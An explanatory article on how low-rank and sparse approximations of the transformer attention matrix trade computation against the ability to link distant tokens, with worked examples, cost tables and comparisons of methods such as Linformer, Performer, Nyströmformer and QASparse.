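# Low-rank and sparse approximations of the attention matrix, and what they cost a model in relating distant tokens

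## The attention matrix and why people approximate it

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which are units of text, image or video such as word pieces or patches. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Their central operation, attention, updates the vector that represents each token by mixing in information from other tokens. The mixing weights form the attention matrix, which has one row and one column per token, so a text of n tokens has n² weights. To reduce computation, low-rank approximations replace this matrix with a product of two thin matrices, while sparse approximations replace it with a matrix of mostly zeros. Critics hold that these replacements lose links between tokens that are far apart in the text.

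### From tokens to the attention matrix

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer for machine translation, with this formula at its core:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

At each layer, the model holds one vector per token. It multiplies each vector by three matrices learned in training to get a query, a key and a value. Comparing one token's query with another's key determines how much of the second token's value the first receives. The matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per token. Queries and keys have length d.

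The product QKᵀ is the score matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the dot product of token i's query with token j's key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Vectors with more components tend to give larger dot products. If the d components of each vector are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by √d because they suspected that large scores would make the gradients of softmax very small. Softmax then raises e to each score and divides each result by its row's total, so every row becomes a set of positive weights that add up to 1. These rows make up the attention matrix, and multiplying it by V gives each token a weighted average of the values.

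This example uses the four tokens "Ana", "ran", "home" and "she", with d = 4, so √d = 2. The numbers below are invented. The four components of a query or key stand for person, action, place and pronoun.

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (10, 0) |
| ran | (1, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 10) |
| home | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 5) |
| she | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (2, 0) |

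The query of "she" looks for a person. Its dot products with the four keys are 4, 0, 0 and 2, and halving them gives 2, 0, 0 and 1. Raising e to these powers gives 7.39, 1, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 12.11. Dividing by that total gives the last row of the attention matrix, and the same steps give the others:

| | Ana | ran | home | she |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 0.175 | 0.475 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
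| **ran** | 0.297 | 0.109 | 0.297 | 0.297 |
| **home** | 0.096 | 0.711 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| **she** | 0.610 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.225 |

The output for "she" is 0.610 × (10, 0) + 0.083 × (0, 10) + 0.083 × (0, 5) + 0.225 × (2, 0), or about (6.55, 1.24). Most of it comes from "Ana", so the vector for the pronoun now carries information about the person it refers to.

A layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own queries, keys, values and attention matrix, so one can link pronouns to names while another links verbs to their objects. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer.

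### The causal mask

A language model learns to predict the next token, so no token may draw on the ones that come after it. The model enforces this with a causal mask: before softmax, it sets every score above the diagonal to −∞, and e to that power is 0. The example becomes

```
         Ana    ran    home   she
Ana     1.000  0      0      0
ran     0.731  0.269  0      0
home    0.107  0.787  0.107  0
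she     0.610  0.083  0.083  0.225
```

A causal mask stops each token from attending to later ones, so it leaves the last token's row unchanged. It cuts the number of query–key pairs per head roughly in half, from n² to n(n+1)/2, but that number still roughly quadruples when n doubles. *PackServe* (2026) uses the masked count to predict how long a server needs to process a prompt.

### What a longer text costs

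The size of the attention matrix hardly mattered for the sentences models processed in 2017. Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that attention needs less computation than a recurrent network, the older design that reads a text token by token, when the text has fewer tokens than the model's vectors have components. Their vectors had 512 components. Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are among the models that now accept a million tokens, according to *MosaicKV* (2026). In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), the Chinese company MiniMax says it wants such lengths for software agents, reasoning over whole code repositories, and memory that persists between sessions.

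MiniMax-M2.7, an open model that uses full attention, has 62 layers of 48 query heads, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (Ho, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). That makes 2,976 attention matrices for one text.

| Tokens | Entries in one n×n table | Entries the mask leaves | Scores over all 2,976 heads | Stored keys and values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 16 million | 8 million | 24 billion | 1 GB |
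| 128,000 | 16.4 billion | 8.2 billion | 24 trillion | 33 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 500 billion | 1.5 quadrillion | 254 GB |

The values in the last column grow linearly with n, while those in the other columns grow quadratically. The columns show separate resource requirements, which arise at different stages of the work.

When a model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens together and computes every score the mask allows, so arithmetic limits the speed of this stage. The model stores the keys and values in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token adds one row to the attention matrix. A row takes only n comparisons, but the model must fetch the whole cache from memory for every new token, so memory speed limits how fast it can write.

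*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gives the size of the cache as 2 × layers × key–value heads × d × tokens × bytes per number, where the 2 stands for keys and values. For MiniMax-M2.7 that is 2 × 62 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 253,952 bytes per token. Its 48 query heads share 8 key–value heads, six to each, which is a common way of saving memory. By Singh's figures, Meta's Llama-3-70B needs 42 GB of cache for 128,000 tokens and 328 GB for a million, more than four of Nvidia's 80 GB H100 processors can hold. The model's weights take up another 140 GB.

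Measured prompt-reading times fit the n² count well. In *SIFT*, Sanovar and Taneja (2026) timed MiniMax M2.5 on four Nvidia H200 processors. Attention took 11% of the time at 8,000 tokens and 63% at 127,000. If attention time grows with n² and everything else with n, the ratio between them should grow with n. Here the prompt grew about 16-fold and the ratio about 14-fold. In *VSPrefill*, Chen (2026) tested longer prompts on a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. At 256,000 tokens, attention took 58 seconds, almost 90% of the wait for the first word of the answer.

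For the writing stage, Ho and colleagues estimate that reading the cache takes 94% to 99% of the time in each step at a million tokens in models with full-attention layers. They calculated this from the hardware's speed for a server handling many requests at once, and did not measure it. At 128,000 tokens, their estimate for the same models is 67% to 95%.

### Faster exact attention

Better engineering has removed much of the waste from this computation. The best-known example is FlashAttention (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022). Earlier programs wrote the full n×n table to the processor's large, slow memory and then read it back. FlashAttention splits the table into blocks that fit in the small, fast memory on the chip and never stores the whole table.

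Softmax divides by the total of a full row, but a block holds only part of one, so FlashAttention keeps a running total. In the row for "she", a first block with "Ana" and "ran" contributes 7.39 + 1 = 8.39, and a second with "home" and "she" contributes 1 + 2.72 = 3.72. The sum is 12.11, the same divisor as before. The real program also tracks the largest score so far, which keeps the exponentials from overflowing.

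FlashAttention's result is exact, and its extra memory grows linearly with n. In Dao and colleagues' test on GPT-2 medium with 1,024 tokens, it cut the data moved to and from slow memory from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB, and the running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The number of operations rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion because the program recomputes some blocks during training. FlashAttention spends less time on each entry but still computes all n² of them.

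Optimizing the code for exact attention can't make it much faster than it already is. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 71% of the peak arithmetic rate of Nvidia's B200 processor, so a perfect program on the same chip could run at most 1.4 times faster. But going from 128,000 tokens to a million multiplies the number of entries in the attention matrix by 61.

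### Rank and sparsity

To scale better than n², a method must avoid computing most of the attention matrix. Low rank and sparsity make this possible, as two simple examples show. The left matrix has low rank because every token averages all four values, and the right one is sparse because every token copies only its own.

```
¼  ¼  ¼  ¼          1  0  0  0
¼  ¼  ¼  ¼          0  1  0  0
¼  ¼  ¼  ¼          0  0  1  0
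¼  ¼  ¼  ¼          0  0  0  1
```

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. The left matrix has rank 1, since all its rows are the same. It equals UW, where U is a column of four 1s and W is a row of four ¼s. In general, an n×n matrix of rank r is the product of an n×r matrix U and an r×n matrix W.

The saving comes from multiplying W by V first, which avoids building the n×n table. Let V have two columns, as in the example with "Ana". Computing (UW)V builds the 4×4 table and then takes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 multiplications to apply it to V. Computing U(WV) gives the same answer with 16. WV takes 8 and yields one averaged value, and multiplying by U takes another 8 and copies that value into four rows. For each column of V, the number of multiplications falls from n² to 2nr, which is 640 times fewer at 128,000 tokens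 and rank 100.

A sparse matrix has few nonzero entries. The right matrix has 4 out of 16, and a program that skips the zeros needs 8 multiplications instead of 32. With k nonzero entries per row, each column of V takes nk multiplications instead of n². At 128,000 tokens and k = 100, that is 1,280 times fewer.

Low rank and sparsity don't imply each other. The averaging matrix has rank 1 but no zeros, while the copying matrix has only one nonzero entry per row but full rank.

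Real attention matrices are rarely exactly sparse or exactly low-rank. Softmax never outputs a true zero, so a sparse replacement always drops some weight. The 4×4 matrix without the mask has rank 3, because its first row equals 0.39 times the second plus 0.61 times the third. With the mask, each row has one more nonzero entry than the row above it, so the rank is 4. For the same reason, a masked attention matrix of any length has full rank, and a low-rank replacement can only approximate it. The usual measure of the difference is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two matrices.

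Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods*, explain that people expect close approximations because experiments on several models suggest that attention matrices can be nearly sparse or nearly low-rank. An approximation method still has to find the factors, or the positions of the large entries, without first computing the whole matrix, which would remove the saving. QKᵀ is already a product of two thin matrices, with rank at most d (128 in MiniMax-M2.7), but softmax raises e to each individual score, so KᵀV can't be computed first.

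### What relating distant tokens means

Attention links any two tokens in a single step, however far apart they are, whereas in a recurrent network the signal has to pass through every position in between. Vaswani and colleagues gave this difference as one of their reasons for preferring attention. Approximating the attention matrix puts this direct access at risk.

The simplest case is looking something up, as when a user asks for a passkey that appeared once, 100,000 tokens earlier. Some head has to put a large weight on the passkey's column in the row of the token that produces the answer. If the approximation sets that entry to zero, that head cannot fetch the passkey.

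Code makes the matching harder. For example, a function may use a variable called `timeout` that is set in another file. The attention weight must then fall on the line that sets it and not on the dozens of others that mention similar names. The code-repository questions in Ho and colleagues' test have 103,000 tokens of context on average and 236,000 at most.

Other questions require combining facts from separate passages. Ho and colleagues give the example of asking how long after its founding a company went public. One passage gives the founding year as 2003, and a much later one gives the year it listed its shares as 2011. Neither contains the answer, 8 years, so the model needs links to both passages and must then subtract.

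A model can fail at these tasks for reasons unrelated to approximation. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* that a longer window alone does not make a model use distant evidence reliably, because longer text also contains more distractions. A fair test of an approximation therefore compares it with full attention in an otherwise similar model.

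Can a low-rank or sparse matrix replace the attention matrix without losing the links between distant tokens that a model needs? Does the answer change if the model computes the low-rank factors or the sparsity pattern for each text, instead of using ones its designers fixed in advance?

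## What "fixed" and "input-dependent" mean, and the argument premise by premise

"Fixed" can refer to an approximation's layout or its budget. The layout is fixed when the designers choose the token pairs the model may compare, or the projection that compresses the text, before the model processes any text. The budget is fixed when the model keeps the same rank, or the same number of entries per row, for every text. A top-k method with k = 500 has a fixed budget but an input-dependent layout, because it searches each text for the 500 best keys per query.

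The budget matters because some questions need more links than others. Suppose a server log has one error line per 1,000 tokens, and a user asks how many errors it contains. At 100,000 tokens the answer depends on 100 lines, and at a million it depends on 1,000. A query that can attend to only 500 tokens can cover the errors in the shorter log but misses at least half of those in the longer one, however well the model chooses the tokens. The model could still answer if it stored a running count in tokens along the way.

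*MonarchAttention* (Yaras, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts earlier methods into low-rank and sparse ones. The table below sorts eight methods by layout and budget instead.

| Method | What the designers set | What the model works out from the text | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | The pairs: each token and its nearest neighbours | Weights on those pairs | Constant: window width |
| Linformer | A learned matrix that compresses keys and values | Weights on the compressed rows | Constant: rank |
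| Linear attention | The function that makes feature vectors | The feature vectors, and so both factors | Constant: number of features |
| Nyström landmarks | The number of landmarks | The sampled rows and columns | Constant: number of landmarks |
| Reformer's hashing | The group size | Which similar tokens share a group | Constant: group size |
| Top-k, constant k | k | Which k tokens or blocks each query reads | Constant: k |
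| Monarch factors | The grid of rank-one blocks | The factors of every block | Grows with n: about 2√n numbers per row |
| QASparse | Blocks of 128×128 and a coverage target | Which blocks to read, and how many | Varies by head and by block of queries |

Only the sliding window and Linformer have a strictly fixed layout. Linear attention is harder to classify. Its factors depend on the text, but all information about earlier tokens has to fit in the product KᵀV, which *MixFormer* (2026) describes as a compressed global memory of d×d numbers. The size of that memory doesn't depend on the number of tokens.

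Most methods called adaptive are therefore only partly adaptive. Linear attention, Nyström landmarks, hashing and top-k keep a constant budget, while Monarch factors and QASparse work within a block grid that the designers chose. *RouteSparse* (2026) describes a method that picks a pattern and a budget for each layer and head as the text arrives, but only from a preset library of four patterns and a preset list of budgets.

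### Letting the text set the budget

Measurements suggest that a constant budget fits real attention badly. Ahmad and Yun (2026), in *SpotAttention*, attached a small scoring network to trained Qwen3 models and kept as many blocks as were needed to cover a set share of the predicted attention weight. On texts of 16,000 tokens, early layers kept 70% to 85% of the context, and layers in the last third kept 5% to 15%. The budget needed can also vary with the subject. In *Neural Attention Search Linear* (2026), a model chooses between softmax and linear attention for each token, and one of its heads used more softmax attention on computer code than on questions about stories.

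A constant share doesn't always reduce accuracy, though, even when demand is uneven. Ahmad and Yun also tried sparse attention over half the context in every layer, and scores stayed within one standard error of full attention on all five models they tested. They used sparse attention only while the models wrote their answers.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *QASparse*, go furthest in letting the text decide. They found that nearby queries can need very different numbers of tokens to cover the same 90% of their attention weight. Their method sets the budget as follows:

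1. At each layer, it averages the queries over all heads, does the same for the keys, and scores the averages against each other. This gives one ranking of the earlier tokens that all heads share.
2. It takes one query in every 128 and computes that query's exact attention weights in each head. It then counts how far down the shared ranking it must go to collect 95% of the weight.
3. It fits straight lines to ten neighbouring counts at a time and averages the predictions, which gives each block of 128 queries its own budget.
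4. For up to eight key blocks on either side of the cutoff, sampled queries vote with their real scores on which blocks to keep. The number of blocks stays the same.

Chen and colleagues tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. At 128,000 tokens on RULER, a set of synthetic lookup, tracing and counting tasks, two models scored within 0.3 points of full attention and the other two about 1.6 points above it. Attention ran 2.81 times faster than with FlashAttention-2. They also ran ProxyAttn, which gives each head one budget for all its queries. On retrieving a value by its key from a very long text, Llama-3.1-8B scored 60 with full attention, 56 with QASparse and 40 with ProxyAttn. Since QASparse also adds the vote, the budget may not explain the whole difference between QASparse and ProxyAttn.

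QASparse is sparse only while the model reads the prompt. The last two blocks of queries attend to everything before them, and so does every token of the answer. The step that retrieves the passkey or the value therefore uses exact attention, so these scores don't establish whether the approximation could have retrieved it. The number of comparisons also still grows with n². At 128,000 tokens, computing exact weights for one query in 128 takes about 64 million comparisons per head, compared with 8.2 billion for full attention.

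### The four premises

The case against fixed approximations runs as follows:

1. The attention matrices of strong models hold more than a fixed low-rank or sparse form can.
2. What the fixed form loses matters to the model's output.
3. Depth, extra heads and training do not make up for the loss.
4. Factors or selections that the model computes for each input keep what matters, at an acceptable cost.

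If all four premises hold, fixed approximations should fall short of the best models, but input-dependent ones need not. Yaras and colleagues argue for much of this, saying that low-rank methods make poor drop-in replacements because many attention matrices are strongly diagonal and so have high rank, and that a fixed sparse mask can't move its entries to suit the data. But they want to replace attention in a trained model without further training, so their argument doesn't address premise 3.

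Premise 1 would fail if one layout, chosen once and with a constant budget, left little squared error on new and longer texts. Showing that each matrix is sparse or low-rank by itself would not refute it. Suppose the last of four tokens draws only on token 1 in one text and only on token 2 in another. The two rows, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), each have one nonzero entry. The fixed row closest to both is their average, (½, ½, 0, 0), which has a squared error of ½ against each, while a method that chooses one entry per text makes no error.

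A large squared error can still be harmless, so premise 2 is a separate claim. For example, a text might state a passkey twice, and a row might put half its weight on each copy. An approximation that keeps only one copy turns (½, ½) into (1, 0), again with a squared error of ½. If the two copies have the same value vector, the output doesn't change. To refute premise 2, someone would have to put the approximation into a strong model and find that the model's answers remain accurate, including on questions that need distant passages.

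One objection to premise 3 is that a token that can't see a distant passage may still get its content through a relay, in which one layer copies the information to a token halfway and the next layer passes it on. *O(n) Connections are Expressive Enough* (2020) supports this objection by proving that sparse transformers whose number of connections grows only in proportion to n can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences. The proof shows that suitable weights exist in some network, but not that training finds them in a network of practical size. A model trained from the start with a fixed approximation would refute premise 3 if it matched a full-attention model of the same size on long-distance tasks.

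Premise 4 can fail on quality or on speed. In Ahmad and Yun's measurements at 128,000 tokens, an earlier method, Twilight, spent 4.59 milliseconds per token choosing what to read and 1.49 reading it. Their own network cut the choosing time to 1.55 milliseconds. If choosing always took about as long as full attention, input-dependent methods would have no advantage.

### One set of weights, many patterns

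*On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices* (Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller, 2021) contains a proof that bears on premise 1. The proof concerns whether one attention head, with its learned matrices held constant, can produce many different sparse patterns when only its input changes. It considers every n×n matrix in which each row sums to 1, each row and column has at most k nonzero entries, and nonzero entries in the same row differ by at most a factor γ.

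Their theorem says that a single pair of query and key matrices serves all of these targets. For each target there is an input whose attention matrix comes close to it, in the following sense. An entry that should be zero is less than ε₁ times any entry in its row that shouldn't be, and the ratios between the nonzero entries are right to within a factor of e^ε₂. It is enough for the head's width d to be at least

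32 ε₂⁻² k² · max(ln γ − ln ε₁ + ε₂, 1)² · (2 ln n + ln(n−1) + ln 2)

Likhosherstov and colleagues work backwards from the target. They take logarithms to get the scores that softmax would need, then factor that score matrix into two n×n matrices. A random projection shrinks each factor to width d/2 while nearly preserving the gaps between scores in the same row. Only those gaps matter, because softmax divides each row by its total. The two shrunken factors, placed side by side, become the input. The query matrix picks out the first half of the input and the key matrix the second, so neither matrix depends on the target.

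The required width grows with the logarithm of n. With k = 1, γ = 1, ε₁ = 0.15 and ε₂ = 1.41, the formula gives a width of about 4,500 at 4,000 tokens and 7,400 at a million. Both are far larger than the width of a head in MiniMax-M2.7, which is 128, but the bound is loose. In simulations at 512 tokens with the same settings, a width of 300 was enough.

For any two tokens, some target in this family links them, so a fixed mask that covered the whole family would have to allow every pair and would save nothing. This shows only what attention can do, because Likhosherstov and colleagues construct the inputs to fit the targets. Real texts may lead to far fewer patterns. Their limit on each column also excludes a common kind of head, in which nearly every token attends to the same token.

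### Attention weights that ignore the input

If fixed approximations were good enough in general, one might try the extreme case of using the same attention weights for every text. Two groups tried this in 2020 on the small models of the time.

*Synthesizer* (Tay, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) replaces the score matrix QKᵀ with a table of numbers that start out random. Softmax turns the table into weights, which are the same for every text. The values still come from the text, so information moves between tokens, but a token's content doesn't affect which tokens it attends to. Training adjusts the table in one version and leaves it random in another. A third version saves parameters by building the table from two n×8 matrices.

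| Test | Full attention | Learned table | Learned table from n×8 factors | Random table, never trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation (BLEU, higher is better) | 27.67 | 27.27 | 27.30 | 23.89 |
| Next-word prediction (perplexity, lower is better) | 38.21 | 40.60 | 42.40 | 50.52 |
| Sentiment of a sentence (accuracy, %) | 92.2 | 91.2 | – | – |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (accuracy, %) | 76.9 | 59.2 | – | – |
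| SuperGLUE, a set of comprehension tasks | 70.3 | 61.1 | – | – |

BLEU scores a translation by its overlap with human ones. A perplexity of 40 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely words. The learned table nearly matches full attention on translation and sentiment but falls far behind on tasks where the model must compare two passages. Tay and colleagues give the same explanation, that those tasks join the two sentences into one input, so attention has to match words across them. In most cases they also couldn't replace cross-attention, which links the words of a translation to those of its source.

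You, Sun and Iyyer (2020), in *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, used fixed attention weights that were not even learned. Each head's weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on the current token or the one next to it. They are about 0.40 at the centre, 0.24 one token away and 0.05 two tokens away, in every sentence and layer. On English–German translation the model scored 26.3 BLEU, against 26.8 for the ordinary transformer. Hard-coding the cross-attention as well lowered the score to 21.7.

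The feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, seem to make up for some of what hard-coded attention loses. When Weiqiu You and colleagues removed them from four-layer models, the ordinary model lost 1.8 BLEU and the hard-coded one lost 3.2. This supports the objection to premise 3, but only over short distances, because the English sentences in that English–Romanian test averaged 27.4 tokens. The closest thing to a test of distance was subject-verb agreement, which the hard-coded model got right 85.8% of the time and the ordinary model 87.5%. The gap widened as the subject and verb moved apart.

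Later experiments show more clearly what such models can't do. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, gave models a list of up to 30 key–value pairs and asked for the value paired with one key. The standard transformer scored 100%. A model with random attention weights that don't depend on the text scored 11.24%, slightly worse than picking one of the listed values at random (about 13%). The same model matched or beat the standard one on ten-digit addition, balanced brackets and the sentiment of reviews.

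Dong and colleagues also trained a model whose query and key matrices stay random but still act on the text, so its attention weights depend on the input. It scored 97.01% on the same lookup task. The failed model therefore did badly more because its attention weights did not depend on the input than because they were untrained.

Better models also seem to rely more on this dependence. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) took six trained models of the BERT family, which read a whole text at once, and replaced every attention matrix with its average over many texts. Scores fell by 8% on average, and the models that had scored highest lost the most. Replacing only half the matrices lowered scores little or not at all. Six models are weak evidence of a trend, but the trend supports the argument, whose premises concern strong models.

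Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, applied the test to language models with longer contexts. Halfway through training, they found the quarter of heads whose attention varied least from text to text and replaced their attention weights with a fixed average pattern. Perplexity rose by 0.77% in a model with 124 million parameters and by 0.51% in one with a billion. Freezing half the heads raised it by about 2.5% and 2.0%. When a quarter of the smaller model's heads were frozen only after training had finished, perplexity rose by 8.2%, so the second half of training made up for much of the damage.

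A small rise in perplexity can hide much worse predictions of the few words that depend on distant text, so Li and colleagues also tested lookup. They trained the smaller models to find values among 8 key–value pairs and then tested them on 64. The partly frozen model got 54.4% right, and the model with ordinary attention got less than 30%. The heads that still computed their weights from the text were evidently enough for the task, which suggests that a model needs input-dependent attention in only some of its heads.

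## Low-rank approximations and what a cap on rank rules out

The frozen patterns in those experiments did not depend on the text. Low-rank methods keep some dependence on it, but their thin factors cap the rank of the attention matrix at a fixed width r, however long the text is. Linformer, linear attention and Nyströmformer build these factors in different ways.

### Linformer

The method in *Linformer* (2020) shortens the tables of keys and values before computing any scores. Multiplying K by a learned r×n matrix E leaves r rows, each a weighted sum of all n keys, and a second learned matrix F does the same to the values. Attention becomes

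softmax(Q(EK)ᵀ/√d) FV

The softmax table has r columns instead of n, so the work grows with nr. In the grouping (softmax(Q(EK)ᵀ/√d) F) V, the n×n matrix that multiplies the values is the product of an n×r matrix and an r×n matrix, so its rank is at most r.

E and F are the same for every text. At 128,000 tokens and r = 256, each compressed row stands for 500 tokens on average. If a row of F averaged 500 neighbouring values, a passkey among them would contribute only 1/500 of the result. The softmax can weight one of the 256 rows more heavily but can't single out a token within it.

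*Linformer* contains a theorem that an r independent of n is enough for any chosen error, but Serret and colleagues call the theorem's assumptions very restrictive. The design also suits language models badly because, as the survey *Efficient Transformers* (2020) notes, the projection mixes the whole sequence, which makes it hard to keep later tokens from influencing earlier ones.

### Linear attention and Performer

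Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, removed softmax. They replaced e^(q·k/√d) with φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is a function that turns a query or key into a vector of r numbers, called features. The output for a token with query q is then

φ(q)ᵀH / φ(q)ᵀs, where H = Σ φ(k)vᵀ and s = Σ φ(k)

Both sums run over the keys and values so far and don't involve the query. The model can therefore keep H and s as a running state, add one term to each per token, and discard the keys and values.

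The four tokens "Ana", "ran", "home" and "she" show how this works. None of their queries or keys has a negative component, so φ can simply leave them unchanged. After the fourth token the state is:

| Key component | Row of H | Entry of s |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 × (10, 0) + 1 × (2, 0) = (22, 0) | 3 |
| Action | 2 × (0, 10) = (0, 20) | 2 |
| Place | 2 × (0, 5) = (0, 10) | 2 |
| Pronoun | 1 × (2, 0) = (2, 0) | 1 |

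The query of "she" is (2, 0, 0, 0). Multiplying it by H gives 2 × (22, 0) = (44, 0), and multiplying it by s gives 2 × 3 = 6, so the output is (44, 0) / 6 ≈ (7.33, 0). This puts a weight of ⅔ on "Ana" and ⅓ on "she", compared with 0.61 and 0.225 under softmax. Doubling the query would raise softmax's weight on "Ana" to 0.85, but linear attention's weight would stay at ⅔ because its numerator and denominator would both double.

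Katharopoulos and colleagues reported predictions up to 4,000 times faster than those of ordinary transformers on very long sequences, with similar performance. Without a causal mask, the attention matrix is φ(Q)φ(K)ᵀ with each row divided by its total. Dividing the rows doesn't raise the rank, so it is at most r, the number of features.

The method in *Rethinking Attention with Performers* (2020), known as Performer, chooses φ to imitate softmax. It draws r random vectors w with normally distributed components and computes one feature from each:

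e^(w·x − |x|²/2) / √r

If the queries and keys already include the scaling by √d, the expected value of φ(q)·φ(k) over random draws of φ is exactly e^(q·k).

The estimate from a single draw can be far off, however. With r independent random vectors, its variance relative to its squared mean is (e^(|q+k|²) − 1)/r. If a query equals its key and e^(q·k) = 1,000, then |q+k|² is four times the natural logarithm of 1,000, and the relative variance is about 10¹²/r. Even a rough estimate of that one match would take about a trillion features. The estimate is good when queries and keys are short vectors, but such vectors can't produce sharp attention.

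### Nyströmformer

The Nyström method reconstructs a matrix from some of its rows and columns. If a 2×2 matrix of rank 1 has the first row (1, 2) and the first column (1, 3), the missing entry must be 3 × 1⁻¹ × 2 = 6. For a matrix of rank r, the same method works with r suitable rows and columns.

*Nyströmformer* (2021) applies it to attention with r landmark queries Q̃ and r landmark keys K̃:

softmax(QK̃ᵀ/√d) × softmax(Q̃K̃ᵀ/√d)⁺ × softmax(Q̃Kᵀ/√d)

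The ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. The three factors have sizes n×r, r×r and r×n, so their product again has rank at most r.

The usual way to choose landmarks is to cut the text into r segments and average the queries, and separately the keys, within each one. *Continual Low-Rank Scaled Dot-product Attention* (2024) also describes a variant that picks landmarks one at a time, each as close to perpendicular as possible to those already picked.

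### A thousand lookups

Suppose a context holds 1,000 key–value pairs, followed by 1,000 queries that each need a different pair. Full attention can put nearly all of each query's weight on the right key. The needed 1,000×1,000 block of the attention matrix is a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in every row and column.

Any matrix of rank 64 approximates this block with a squared error of at least 936, which is 93.6% of the block's squared norm (the sum of its squared entries). The rows of such a matrix all lie in some 64-dimensional subspace of the 1,000-dimensional space of possible rows. The block is a permutation matrix, so each of its rows is a vector of length 1 along a different axis. The closest point to that row in the subspace is its projection, so the squared error in the row is at least 1 minus the projection's squared length. The squared lengths of all 1,000 projections add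 up to 64, the dimension of the subspace, so the total squared error is at least 1,000 − 64 = 936.

This is a special case of the Eckart–Young theorem. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions. By the theorem, the best rank-r approximation leaves a squared error equal to the sum of the squares of all but the r largest singular values. A permutation matrix has 1,000 singular values of 1, so keeping any one direction reduces the error as much as keeping any other.

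If the values are random and unrelated to the keys, the expected squared error of the retrieved values is also 93.6% of their squared norm. The error falls only linearly with rank, so reducing it to 10% takes rank 900. With 128-component values, the linear-attention state would then hold about 116,000 numbers, compared with 256,000 for the full cache of keys and values, and it would have to grow with each additional pair to keep the error at 10%.

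This result has two limitations. The cap applies to each head, so 16 heads of rank 64 could in principle divide the 1,000 pairs among them, though not 100,000 pairs. The calculation also assumes that the model must recover the values through a weighted sum. A 64×64 state of 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits, more than the roughly 23,000 bits in 1,000 seven-digit numbers, so counting bits doesn't rule out the lookups, and later layers might decode some answers from a blurred sum. The cap does rule out the set of sharp weights that makes lookup easy for softmax.

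### The causal mask

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MHLA*, state the cap for the whole n×n matrix of linear attention. That is correct without a mask, as in image models. It is wrong for a masked language model, whose attention matrix can have full rank. Take the smallest possible case, with one feature that always equals 1. Each token then averages all the values so far, and for four tokens the attention matrix is

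```
1    0    0    0
½    ½    0    0
⅓    ⅓    ⅓    0
¼    ¼    ¼    ¼
```

This matrix has rank 4, and its n×n version has rank n, even though the model's entire memory is one running average. The cap on rank applies instead to parts of the matrix, such as the 2×2 block at the lower left, which has rank 1.

The general proof uses the rectangle made of the rows after any position t and the columns up to t. The mask allows every pair in this rectangle, so the entry for a later query i and an earlier key j is φ(qᵢ)·φ(kⱼ)/zᵢ, where zᵢ is the sum of row i before normalization. The rectangle is therefore the product of a matrix with rows φ(qᵢ)/zᵢ and a matrix with columns φ(kⱼ). The first has r columns and the second has r rows, so the rectangle's rank is at most r.

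Information from the first t tokens reaches later tokens only through the state at t, which has a constant size. The same holds for newer designs such as DeltaNet, which multiply the state by a matrix at every step to make room for new pairs. The weight between two tokens then includes a product of these matrices. Splitting the product at t again gives one factor for the later token and one for the earlier token, each with r numbers.

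In the lookup example, all the queries come after all the pairs. The permutation matrix is such a rectangle, so the mask doesn't help.

### How softmax escapes

The cap does not apply to full attention, even though QKᵀ has low rank, because exponentiating each score separately can turn a low-rank matrix into a full-rank one.

An extreme case needs only two components per vector. Place 1,000 points at equal angles on a circle of radius 1, and let each token's query and key both be its point (cos θ, sin θ). The score between two tokens is the cosine of the angle between them, and the score matrix has rank 2. Now multiply all scores by a scale c. A neighbour's weight, relative to the token's own, is

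e^(−c(1 − cos(2π/1,000)))

The bracket 1 − cos(2π/1,000) is about 0.0000197, so each neighbour's weight falls to a thousandth of the token's own at c ≈ 350,000. Each token then keeps 99.8% of its own weight, and the attention matrix is close to the identity, which has rank 1,000.

Wong (2025), in *Paying Attention to Facts*, proves more generally that for any rank from 2 to n, some n×n matrix of that rank has rank n after softmax. Wong calls the examples somewhat artificial because they need numbers of unlimited size and precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, representable numbers near 350,000 are 2,048 apart, while the scores of neighbours on the circle differ by only 6.9. The required scale also grows with n².

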